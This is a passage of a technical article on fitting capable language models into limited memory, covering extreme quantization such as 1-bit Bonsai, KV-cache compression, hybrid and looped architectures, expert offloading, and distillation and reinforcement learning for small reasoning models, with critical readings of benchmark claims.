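The 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B generates about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to The Decoder, and roughly 672 tokens for each percent of battery charge. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes and use about 15% of the battery. The phone's chip began to slow down from heat after a little over five minutes. The model fits in the phone's memory, but few people would use it there for hard problems.

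PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* followed in September 2026. This ternary model comes from the newer Qwen3.8 27B and scores 83.9 against the original's 85.4, or 98.2%. Tool use falls by only two points and instruction following rises by one. PrismML calls the result practically "lossless", but it also changed the tests. The September average covers 20 benchmarks instead of 15, and uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B scores 83.6 on it rather than 85.0. The rise from 95% to 98% retained therefore mixes better compression with a different exam. The announcement includes no 1-bit version, so the improvement hasn't reached phones. (PrismML has also put a version 2.5 online, as *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF*.)

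### A test from outside the company

All of these scores come from PrismML, which sells compression. The closest thing to an independent check is Sukthanker and Cameron's study, which tested the older Bonsai models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but not the 27B. Bonsai did much worse in that study than in PrismML's own results.

When PrismML (2026) launched 1-bit Bonsai 8B in March, it claimed to cut memory "without sacrificing reasoning performance". In Sukthanker and Cameron's test on recent AIME exams, the uncompressed Qwen3-8B averaged 71, ternary Bonsai 8B 24 and 1-bit Bonsai 8B 13. The table compares these models on three other tests, and its first row shows an ordinary 4-bit build of a much smaller Qwen model.

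| Model | Size | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit build | 1.11 GB | 90.8 | 33.5 | 55.7 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.16 GB | 71.8 | 61.0 | 57.8 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 83.7 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| ThinkBit 8B | 2.08 GB | 92.2 | 47.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit | 16.4 GB | 96.9 | 63.4 | 73.0 |

The first two rows are the most useful for someone with a fixed amount of memory, because both models take about 1.1 GB. One is a small model at 4 bits, and the other has almost five times as many weights at 1 bit. The larger model is far better at short programs and slightly better on knowledge. The smaller one is 19 points better at mathematics that needs a long chain of thought, which is the ability most important to the forecasts. Extreme compression therefore doesn't always beat choosing a smaller model.

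Sukthanker and Cameron are promoting a rival method, ThinkBit, and trained it on mathematical reasoning, which helps it on this test. They also count an answer only if the model finishes its reasoning, a rule that hurts low-bit models. But neither point accounts for the difference between Bonsai and ordinary Qwen builds, which were all scored under the same rule.

The 27B model may lose less accuracy because it is larger. With ThinkBit, Qwen3-1.7B loses 18 points on MATH-500, the 8B model loses 5 and the 14B model loses 3. Ternary Bonsai 8B loses 13 points on MATH-500 in the outside test, while PrismML reports a loss of 0.2 for ternary Bonsai 27B. That gap could come from the larger size and a better compression method, or from the difference in who ran the test. The Decoder reports that Apple and other companies are trying out the models, but until someone else publishes scores for the 27B,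 PrismML's table is best read as an upper estimate.

### Why heavily trained models suffer more

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much a model's loss rises when a developer quantizes it after training. They fitted

extra loss = C · (D^a ÷ N^b) · e^(−P ÷ c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight, and the other letters are positive constants. The damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. It is smaller for larger models, which agrees with ThinkBit's results, and greater for models that have read more text.

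Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as training goes on, so the same rounding destroys more of it. If training is long enough or precision low enough, further training makes the quantized model worse, even though the unquantized one keeps improving.

Small models owe much of their recent progress to longer training. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 22 for a 65B model trained on 1.4 trillion. Longer training and 1-bit weights may both use some of the same spare capacity in a model's weights, so a forecast that multiplies the full gain in capability per parameter by the full reduction in memory may count that capacity twice.

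*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) cites a study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues in which the damage from quantization rises sharply once the developer starts to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, near the end of training. Some of the damage that seems to come from training on more data may therefore come from how training ends, which developers can change fairly easily.

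Kumar and colleagues used a different formula for models that train at low precision from the start. They treat such a model as having fewer parameters than it really has:

effective parameters = N · (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

Each extra bit adds less than the one before. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar curve, while *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes other work that instead adds a separate error term to the loss. The choice of formula affects how a developer with limited memory should divide it between more parameters and more bits per parameter. Taken literally, the formula above implies that more parameters at fewer bits each is always better. But Kumar and colleagues trained their models at 3 to 16 bits, so ternary and binary weights lie outside the range they measured.

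### How much a parameter can store

The number of bits per weight limits how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts whose information content they knew exactly. The models could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and storing the weights at 8 bits didn't reduce this capacity. At that rate, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

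Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any improvement must come from memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated a version of the experiment with random labels and found about 0.8 bits. The figure seems to depend on the type of model and on what it has to memorise.

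Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured how many facts small models store at lower precision. They trained the models on invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, university and employer, and gave every model more facts than it could hold. The table shows results for their models with about 27 million parameters, using the better of two training schedules at each precision. The last column is the number of stored facts divided by the bits per weight, ignoring scales.

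| Bits per weight | Bits of fact per parameter | Bits of fact per bit of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1.58 (ternary) | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 loses almost no facts, and going to 4 still saves a larger share of memory than the share of facts it loses. Below that, the model loses facts about as fast as it saves memory, or faster. If the aim is to store as many facts as possible in a given space, these results favour about 4 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar mention that in 2023 Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, using much larger models and different tests, found that accuracy for a given number of total bits got worse at 3 bits per weight.

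All the low-bit figures in the table come from quantization-aware training. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar instead applied GPTQ or AWQ to a finished 16-bit model, it retained less than a tenth of its facts at 4 bits and none at 3. Ternary models trained on a standard schedule learned many facts and then lost most of them, even though their loss rose only slightly. A shorter final phase with a low learning rate prevented this.

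Real models don't do this badly, since ternary Bonsai 27B still scores 88 on MMLU-Redux. They are hundreds of times larger and may not have filled their capacity, and the benchmark's multiple-choice questions cover fairly well-known subjects. But neither of PrismML's published suites tests recall of obscure facts without answer options, which is where these experiments predict the greatest damage.

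Information theory sets a minimum on the memory a model needs to store facts, whatever the compression method. A one-bit weight can't hold more than one bit of information, and a ternary weight can't hold more than 1.58. A model that holds 2 bits per parameter would therefore lose at least half of that information if converted to binary weights, and one that holds 3.6 bits would lose at least 72%. Allen-Zhu and Li's 14 billion bits of knowledge would need at least 1.75 GB in a perfectly efficient format. At the 4-bit rate in the table, they need about 5.7 GB, which is nearly all the memory an iPhone app can use. This minimum applies only to facts, and storage experiments can't show how little memory reasoning needs.

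### Four halvings and no more

Going from 16 bits per weight to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 halves the memory four times. The memory can't be halved a fifth time this way, because a weight's sign alone takes one bit. Some formats can average less than one bit per weight by encoding a block of weights together, but the weights in a block can then no longer vary independently, so the model in effect has fewer parameters.

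People who run models at home already get much of this saving from 4-bit builds. A practical 4-bit build takes about 5.3 bits per weight, so moving to 1.125 bits makes it 4.7 times smaller, or 2.2 halvings. That equals about eight months of progress at the Densing Law's rate, or about 16 months if the parameters needed halve only every seven months.

At 1.125 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would still take 105 GB, more than three times the memory of an RTX 5090. With 6 GB set aside for the cache, the card could hold about 185 billion parameters instead of 39 billion. A model as good as GLM-5.2 would then have to be four times smaller instead of 19 times. At Osman's rate, that would take seven months instead of 15. This assumes that 1-bit weights don't reduce the model's ability. With losses like those in PrismML's own table, the uncompressed model would have to be better than GLM-5.2, and achieving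 that would use up part of the eight months saved.

Developers can also make this saving only once. A halving time describes repeated reductions, but a developer who has moved from 5.3 bits per weight to 1.125 cannot make a comparable cut the following year. To halve the memory for the weights again, the developer has to find a way to use half as many parameters.

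## Architectures that need less memory

Changing a model's design can save memory that rounding its weights can't. Designers have shrunk the KV cache, moved rarely used experts to slower storage, put facts in lookup tables, and run the same layers several times. Only reusing layers is meant to get the same reasoning from fewer parameters. The other designs help a device hold longer texts or make better use of cheap storage.

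### A smaller KV cache

Designers shrink the KV cache mainly by cutting the number of KV heads or the number of layers that need a cache. Models now routinely share keys and values between heads, which gives Llama 3 8B a cache a quarter the size of Llama 2 7B's. This sharing makes them somewhat less flexible, because heads that share keys can't each index the text differently.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further with latent attention. For each token, a layer stores one short list of numbers, c, from which learned matrices could rebuild every head's key and value. The software doesn't have to rebuild the keys, though. If a head's key is k = U·c, then its score against a query q is

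q · k = q · (U·c) = (Uᵀ·q) · c

The software can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored lists. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of dimension 128, so full keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. It instead stores 512 numbers for c and 64 for the token's position, a total 57 times smaller. At 2 bytes per number, its 61 layers need about 69 KiB per token. Llama 3 8B needs 128 KiB, although DeepSeek-V3 has over 80 times as many parameters. Each comparison takes more arithmetic, but a phone has unused computing capacity while generating text.

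The device can also store the cache in fewer bits. *TurboQuant* (2025), from Google, presents a method that needs no sample data or tuning, which suits a cache that fills up as the model runs. *PolyKV* (2026), which applies it to a cache for several agents, sets out the steps:

1. Multiply each key or value vector by a random rotation matrix. Whatever the text was, each number in the rotated vector now follows nearly the same bell curve.
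2. Round each number to the nearest entry in a fixed list designed for that curve. At 3 bits the list has eight entries, which for a curve with a standard deviation of 1 are ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152. A value of 0.9 becomes 0.756.
3. Store the 3-bit codes. To read the vector, look up the entries and undo the rotation.

For a vector of length 1, the average squared error with b bits is at most

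(√3·π ÷ 2) ÷ 4^b

This is within a factor of 2.7 of the lowest error any method could achieve, and each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. At 3 bits the actual squared error is about 0.03, so a restored vector is typically off by 17% of its length.

If each 128-number vector also has a 16-bit scale, the cache takes 3.125 bits per number instead of 16. The phone in the first section, with 2 GB left after loading an 8B model, could then hold about 78,000 tokens instead of 15,000, which would leave room for much longer chains of thought. But the guarantee covers only the stored vectors, not the model's answers. Sukthanker and Cameron's experiments with low-bit weights showed that errors can harm long reasoning while barely affecting results on short tests, so the compressed cache also needs to be tested on long reasoning.

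### Replacing most of the attention

A hybrid model keeps a few attention layers and replaces the rest with layers whose memory use doesn't grow as the input gets longer. Liquid AI, which makes models for personal devices, built LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking this way. It is one of the smallest reasoning models, and the company says it uses under 900 MB of memory. Its design comes from the company's earlier LFM2 models. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI searched for that design by measuring candidates on real hardware under limits on delay and memory.

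The model has 16 layers. Six use attention, with 8 KV heads of dimension 64, and ten use short convolutions. A short convolution mixes the current token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it, while gates computed from the text control how much gets through. It only has to remember two earlier inputs, so all ten layers together need about 80 KB, however long the text becomes. The attention layers need

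2 × 6 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 12,288 bytes per token

or 12 KiB. With attention in all 16 layers, the figure would be 32 KiB. At 32,768 tokens the hybrid's cache takes 0.4 GB and the all-attention version's would take 1.1 GB.

The model's low parameter count reduces its memory use more than its convolutions do. At 5.3 bits per weight, its 1.2 billion parameters take 0.8 GB. That leaves about 100 MB of the 900 MB for the cache, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens, or 3,000 if every layer used attention. With 32,768 tokens in the cache, this build would need about 1.2 GB, so the 900 MB figure probably applies to a fairly short text or a smaller build.

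The convolutions also help with speed. The LFM2 report claims up to twice the speed of similarly sized models on ordinary processors, in both prefill and decode. The 2.6B version of LFM2 scored 82% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its successor, LFM2.5-2.6B, shared first place in Artificial Analysis's phone tests.

Such layers lose exact recall. A convolution over three tokens reaches two tokens back, so a stack of ten reaches 20 back. Information from earlier tokens has to come through the six attention layers.

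State-space layers, the other common replacement for attention, reach much further. They keep a running summary h, which each new input x updates:

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

The layer computes its output from h, which is the same size after ten tokens as after a million. If A shrinks the old summary by 1% at each step, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. Newer designs, such as Mamba, adjust the update to the input, so the layer can retain what seems important. The layer must still discard information before the question arrives, while attention keeps every token and selects among them afterwards. A summary of S bits can't hold more than S ÷ 33 random ten-digit phone numbers, however well the model is trained, and real layers hold far fewer. The same limit applies to exact details an agent may need later, such as a file name from an hour ago, so designers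 usually keep some attention.

### Keeping experts in slower storage

A device that runs a mixture of experts can keep some of the experts in fast memory and leave the rest somewhere cheaper. Suppose each token needs b bytes of weights, and a share h of them is already in fast memory. Then

time per token ≥ b·h ÷ fast bandwidth + b·(1 − h) ÷ slow bandwidth

The table applies this to a model with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits, or 1.5 GB per token. The laptop's memory transfers 150 GB a second and its drive 5 GB a second. The gaming PC's graphics card memory transfers 1.8 TB a second and its main memory 90 GB a second, about the most two channels of ordinary DDR5 can deliver.

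| Share of weights in slow storage | Laptop with a drive | Gaming PC with main memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| 10% | 26 tokens/s | 410 tokens/s |
| 50% | 6 tokens/s | 110 tokens/s |
| All | 3 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |

Main memory is fast enough to supply every expert, but a drive is useful only if the device rarely reads from it.

This makes Jin's example of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a gaming PC plausible. At 24 tokens a second, each token takes 42 milliseconds, and main memory can deliver about 3.75 GB, or 7.5 billion parameters, in that time. Jin's speed is therefore possible if each token needs no more than that from outside the graphics card and the main processor computes those experts without copying them to the card. But with at least 110 GB of weights outside the card, the PC would need about 128 GB of main memory, which is expensive in 2026.

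*SmallThinker* (2025) addresses the harder case, in which the experts are stored on a drive. It describes two models trained for local use from the start. One has 21 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and ran within 8 GiB of memory. The other has 4 billion, with 0.6 billion active, and ran within 1 GiB. Their 4-bit weights take about 11.8 GB and 2.3 GB, so more than a quarter of the larger model and more than half of the smaller one stayed on the drive. Other models slowed down badly under the same limits because they made many small, scattered reads, which drives handle much worse than long, continuous ones.

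Apple takes a different approach with AFM 3 Core Advanced, an on-device model announced in June 2026. According to 9to5Mac, the model has 20 billion parameters and activates up to 4 billion at a time. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* quotes Apple's explanation that flash storage is too slow to swap experts for every token. The router instead picks a set of experts for the whole prompt and periodically revises the choice, while a large group of shared experts stays loaded.

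The difference in speed is large. Suppose the flash delivers 3 GB a second and the active parameters take 2 GB. If the phone had to load all of them again for each token, a 500-token answer would take almost six minutes. If it loads them once and then reads them from memory at 77 GB a second, the answer takes about 14 seconds. (The shared experts would narrow the gap, because they never have to move.)

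The drawback is that the model must use the same set of experts for a whole stretch of text, even when a prompt jumps from French poetry to tax law. The extra 16 billion parameters probably help most with knowledge, since Li found that a model's total parameters predict its recall of facts better than its active parameters do. But facts stored in an expert don't help with the current answer if the router left that expert in flash.

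Reading weights from drives also takes power. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) argues against the practice for that reason. It simulated Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1 on data-centre hardware, so its numbers don't transfer to a phone, but energy use matters more on a phone because it runs on a battery.

### Looking facts up in a table

Storing a fact in an expert is inefficient because the device has to load millions of weights to retrieve it. A memory layer instead stores facts in a large table of learned vectors. The model computes a query, finds the rows whose keys match it best, and adds a weighted mix of those rows to its working state. Designers reduce the computation this search takes by building each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves give a million keys, but the model makes only 2,000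 comparisons.

The query depends on what the model has computed so far, so the device can't fetch the rows in advance. Engram, which researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek present in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), avoids this by using only the last few tokens of the text to find rows. As soon as those tokens exist, the device can start fetching the rows from main memory while the early layers run. The paper reports that the added delay is negligible.

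If each token needs 16 rows of 2 KB, the device moves 32 KB per token, almost 50,000 times less than the 1.5 GB of experts in the earlier example. Even a drive that takes 0.1 milliseconds to respond for each row could supply all 16, one after another, in under 2 milliseconds.

The researchers also tested different ways to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and the table. A combination worked best, and performance worsened towards either extreme. A 27B model with Engram beat an ordinary mixture of experts with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Their analysis suggests that with the table, the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

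That comparison doesn't show whether a small network with a big table can match a much larger network, which is what a laptop owner would want to know. Engram also looks things up by wording. A museum's name can retrieve what the table associates with it, but the network still has to connect this with a question about when the museum opened. Storage is hardly a constraint. Allen-Zhu and Li's 14 billion bits of knowledge would take 17.5 GB even in a format that wasted nine tenths of its space, and many phones could hold that in flash. Search engines and other tools go further by keeping the facts outside the model.

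### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs its first few layers once, a middle block several times, and its last few layers once. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), theorists have since proved that looped transformers with a fixed number of parameters can simulate any program, and the looped language model Ouro reportedly matches models two to three times its size.

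Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found a smaller benefit. They trained 116 models that ran the middle block one, two, four or eight times, and replaced the parameter count in the usual scaling formula with

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec the number in the loop, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through one block would be as good as four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so four passes through one block are about as good as 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Looping therefore saves about 30% of the memory, which is less than two months of progress at the Densing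 Law's rate.

Adding parallel channels between passes improved the loop, raising φ to 0.65. A common shortcut, training only the last few passes, lowered φ to 0.38.

More passes eventually stop helping. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a Meta study, describe the gain with a formula that levels off:

effective parameters = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) ÷ κ₂))

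N is the number of stored parameters, N_loop is the number in the loop, R is the number of passes, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. When fitted to models with up to eight passes, the formula predicted the loss of models with 16 with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula like Schwethelm's, which puts no ceiling on the gain from extra passes. *Parcae* (2026) also found that returns level off when a trained model runs extra passes, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) also uses a bounded gain.

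Loss may understate how much looping helps reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained a looped mixture of experts with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using the same amount of computation. With five passes, the looped model uses 1.8 times as much computation per token. BBH tests reasoning, and the two trivia sets at the bottom test factual recall.

| Benchmark | Looped, 1.3B | Ordinary, 2.9B |
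|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| BBH | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| MMLU | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| TriviaQA | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 9.9 | 13.8 |
| Average of 14 tests | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The looped model uses less than half as much memory for weights as the other model. It reasons about as well but answers a third fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Looping therefore cuts the memory needed for this level of reasoning by about half. This is close to the trade-off Karpathy wanted for his cognitive core, though both models are weak by 2026 standards.

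Looping a block reduces the memory the weights occupy, but memory traffic stays as high as in a deeper model because a phone has to fetch the block from main memory again on every pass. Each pass can also produce its own keys and values, which take up part of the memory saved. Schwethelm and colleagues note that, for a fixed parameter count, the KV cache then grows with the number of passes, which is a drawback on a phone.

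Chen and colleagues used their formula to choose the best design for a given training budget. With 3 GB for 4-bit weights, the best design was a model that runs its middle layers twice. With 10 GB, it was a model with more experts that runs those layers once. They counted only the weights, and a realistic limit that included the cache would make repeating layers less attractive.

### Two tiny networks that solve puzzles

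The most striking claims about small memory concern two looped networks that solve puzzles. In June 2025, Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million. At 16 bits per parameter, TRM's weights take up 14 MB. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize, according to the competition's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

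TRM works with the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z of numbers that serves as a chain of thought.

1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times, which completes one round of improvement.
4. It runs up to 16 rounds, each starting from the previous round's y and z.

The network has two layers, so a full run passes through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers. HRM does something similar with two networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details.

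Both networks were tested on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The table shows the percentages Jolicoeur-Martineau reports. Those for HRM and TRM are from the public puzzles.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
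| Network without a loop | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Custom system using Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |

The language models date from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed all these scores. Still, a model with 7 million parameters beat one with 671 billion, which is remarkable. On very hard Sudokus, a version of TRM solved 87%, HRM solved 55%, and the language models in the comparison solved none.

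### Where the puzzle scores come from

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, analyzed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for a model of its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

HRM's two-speed design contributed little to its score. When the analysts trained an ordinary transformer of the same size in the same way, it came within about five points of HRM. The outer loop, which feeds an answer back in for improvement, mattered far more. One refinement loop raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and eight loops doubled it. Most of that benefit came from training, so a long "thinking" phase at run time explains less of the score than the design suggests. A network trained with 16 loops but tested with only one still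 beat a network trained with one loop by more than 15 points.

HRM also trained on the worked examples, but not the test answers, from the 400 evaluation puzzles, along with 560 other puzzles and many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies. When the analysts removed the 560 other puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from learning the specific evaluation puzzles. The contest's rules allow this, but it differs from giving a language model a new puzzle in its prompt, without first training it on that puzzle's examples.

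HRM answers a puzzle from the test grid and an identification number, without the worked examples. It must learn during training which rule goes with each number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data. TRM also depends on these numbers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM scores zero when given a wrong number. It also found that voting across altered copies of each puzzle adds almost 11 points, and that TRM reaches most of its accuracy after the first recursion step.

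TRM also needs memory for a table that holds a separate vector of 512 values for each altered copy of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the table could hold up to 490 million values, about 70 times as many as the network whose parameters are counted as TRM's size.

These results don't show general reasoning in a few megabytes. To learn its ARC puzzles, TRM trained for about three days on four data-centre chips with 320 GB of memory between them. Solving a new kind of puzzle would require training it again. The best design also changes with the task. The version that solved 87% of the Sudokus solved none of the mazes, and the version that did best on mazes solved 75% of the Sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that extra layers made TRM worse and suspects overfitting, because the Sudoku training set has only 1,000 puzzles. If so, small size helps when data is scarce, which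 it usually isn't for a language model. She also points out that TRM can give only one answer to each question.

### Taking the loop into language

Researchers began to adapt HRM to language in 2026. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) put HRM's loop inside a compact language model, noting that the original couldn't write text. In Sapient's own attempt, *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model in 46 hours for about $1,500. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, 56.2% on MATH and 60.7% on MMLU. These scores were competitive with those of several open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had trained on at least a hundred times as many tokens.

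The loop accounts for only part of this. HRM-Text was trained on questions and answers instead of raw web text. It was trained to predict only the answer, and it could process the whole question at once rather than from left to right. Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately, with equal training computation. An ordinary transformer scored 48.4% on GSM8K. The new training objective and way of reading raised the score to 75.1%, and adding HRM's architecture raised it to 84.5%. When the architecture was added first, the score rose from 48.4% to 66.2%. The architecture therefore contributed between 9 and 18 of the 36 points, depending on the order.

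HRM-Text also runs the equivalent of four passes through its network for each token, so it is slower than a typical model of its size. TRM's simpler design became unstable at a billion parameters, and the study included no looped version larger than that.

An outside group, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), has since checked some of these scores in *Mimir*. HRM-Text scored 84.8% on GSM8K and 56.0% on MATH, close to the original figures, but 0% on the programming test HumanEval. Sapient's list of training data includes no dataset devoted to code. The outside group also trained its own HRM-style model, Mimir, which has 1.78 billion parameters, on a broader mixture of data. Its second version scored 73% on HumanEval, so the architecture can learn to program.

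Schneider-Kamp and colleagues say that Mimir matches models with up to 9 billion parameters on English tests, where it averaged 77.8 and Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 77.1. This comparison needs some caution. In their tests, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 60.5% on GSM8K, below the 73.7% of the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B, which suggests that the setup suited some models badly. Switching on reasoning raised Gemma 4 E4B from 35% to 69% on MMLU, but they don't report both settings for the Qwen models. Mimir was also 12 points behind Qwen 3.5 9B on MMLU, the test in the English set that depends most on knowledge.

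Wang and colleagues see the same weakness in HRM-Text and propose pairing a compact looped network with a separate store of facts, such as Engram's table. HRM-Text doesn't yet have such a store.

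## Training small models to reason and keeping facts outside them

A model with 3 billion parameters can now match one with 671 billion on competition mathematics, mostly because of how its developers trained it and how long it reasons. Small models are still much weaker at recalling facts and at long searches. This pattern fits Karpathy's proposed cognitive core, a model that would leave most facts out of its weights and look them up. But the mathematics scores make the case for that idea look stronger than it is.

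### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

Distillation gives a small model more to learn from than ordinary text does. Goedecke uses the example of a training sentence that reads "one plus one is five". Ordinary training penalizes a model equally for predicting "5" or "sausage" instead of "five". A small model trained on a large model's probabilities for every possible next token learns that "5" was nearly right.

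To teach a small model to reason, developers often have a large model (the teacher) solve many problems. They keep the chains of thought that reach correct answers and train the small model to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek popularized this method in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 together with small models trained on R1's chains of thought.

In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, retested one of those models and trained their own. They started from two Qwen2.5 models and used two public collections of worked solutions. Mixture of Thoughts has 350,000 solutions written by R1, and OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million written by QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. The scores are percentages.

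| Model | Learned from | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | No worked solutions | 9 | 66 | 31 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | OpenThoughts3 | 51 | 92 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No worked solutions | 10 | 76 | 37 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mixture of Thoughts | 37 | 90 | 48 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OpenThoughts3 | 61 | 95 | 47 | 56 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | R1 | 55 | 92 | 49 | 42 |

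The 3B model trained on OpenThoughts3 beats the 7B model trained on Mixture of Thoughts in mathematics, so better examples made up for having less than half the parameters. But the 3B model scores 8 points lower on GPQA Diamond. That could be because it has less room for scientific knowledge, but OpenThoughts3 also contains far fewer science problems than mathematics problems.

All the distilled models got worse at MBPP's short programming tasks. Bondarenko and colleagues think this is because the tasks are best answered by writing the code straight away, while the models had been trained to reason first. A phone would therefore need a way to turn reasoning off. Qualcomm's solution is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the phone can switch on for hard questions, leaving the original weights unchanged. On the 7B model, training only an adapter gave 56% on AIME 2024, close to the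 61% from training every weight. On the 3B model, which needs less memory, the adapter gave only 18%, compared with 51% from training every weight.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A small model that can solve some problems can improve by practising on its own. This requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or a piece of code that must pass tests. One common version works like this:

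1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in answers with positive results more likely and those in answers with negative results less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore usually distil first, so that the model can solve enough problems to learn from practice.

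The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo applied this to very small models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, which first learned many ways to solve each problem. Reinforcement learning then trained it to favour the ones that worked. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a model twice the size in *VibeThinker-3B*. They began with a 3B Qwen model for programming and trained it on several worked solutions per problem from stronger models. The reinforcement learning gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Finally, the model learned from its own best solutions and practised following instructions.

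The results are unusually strong for a model whose weights take up 1.5 GB at 4 bits each. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
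| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

Sina Weibo measured its own model's scores and took the other models' scores from their developers' reports and public leaderboards. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. They also tested the model on programming contests from April and May 2026, which were less likely to be in its training data, and 123 of its 128 submissions passed on the first attempt.

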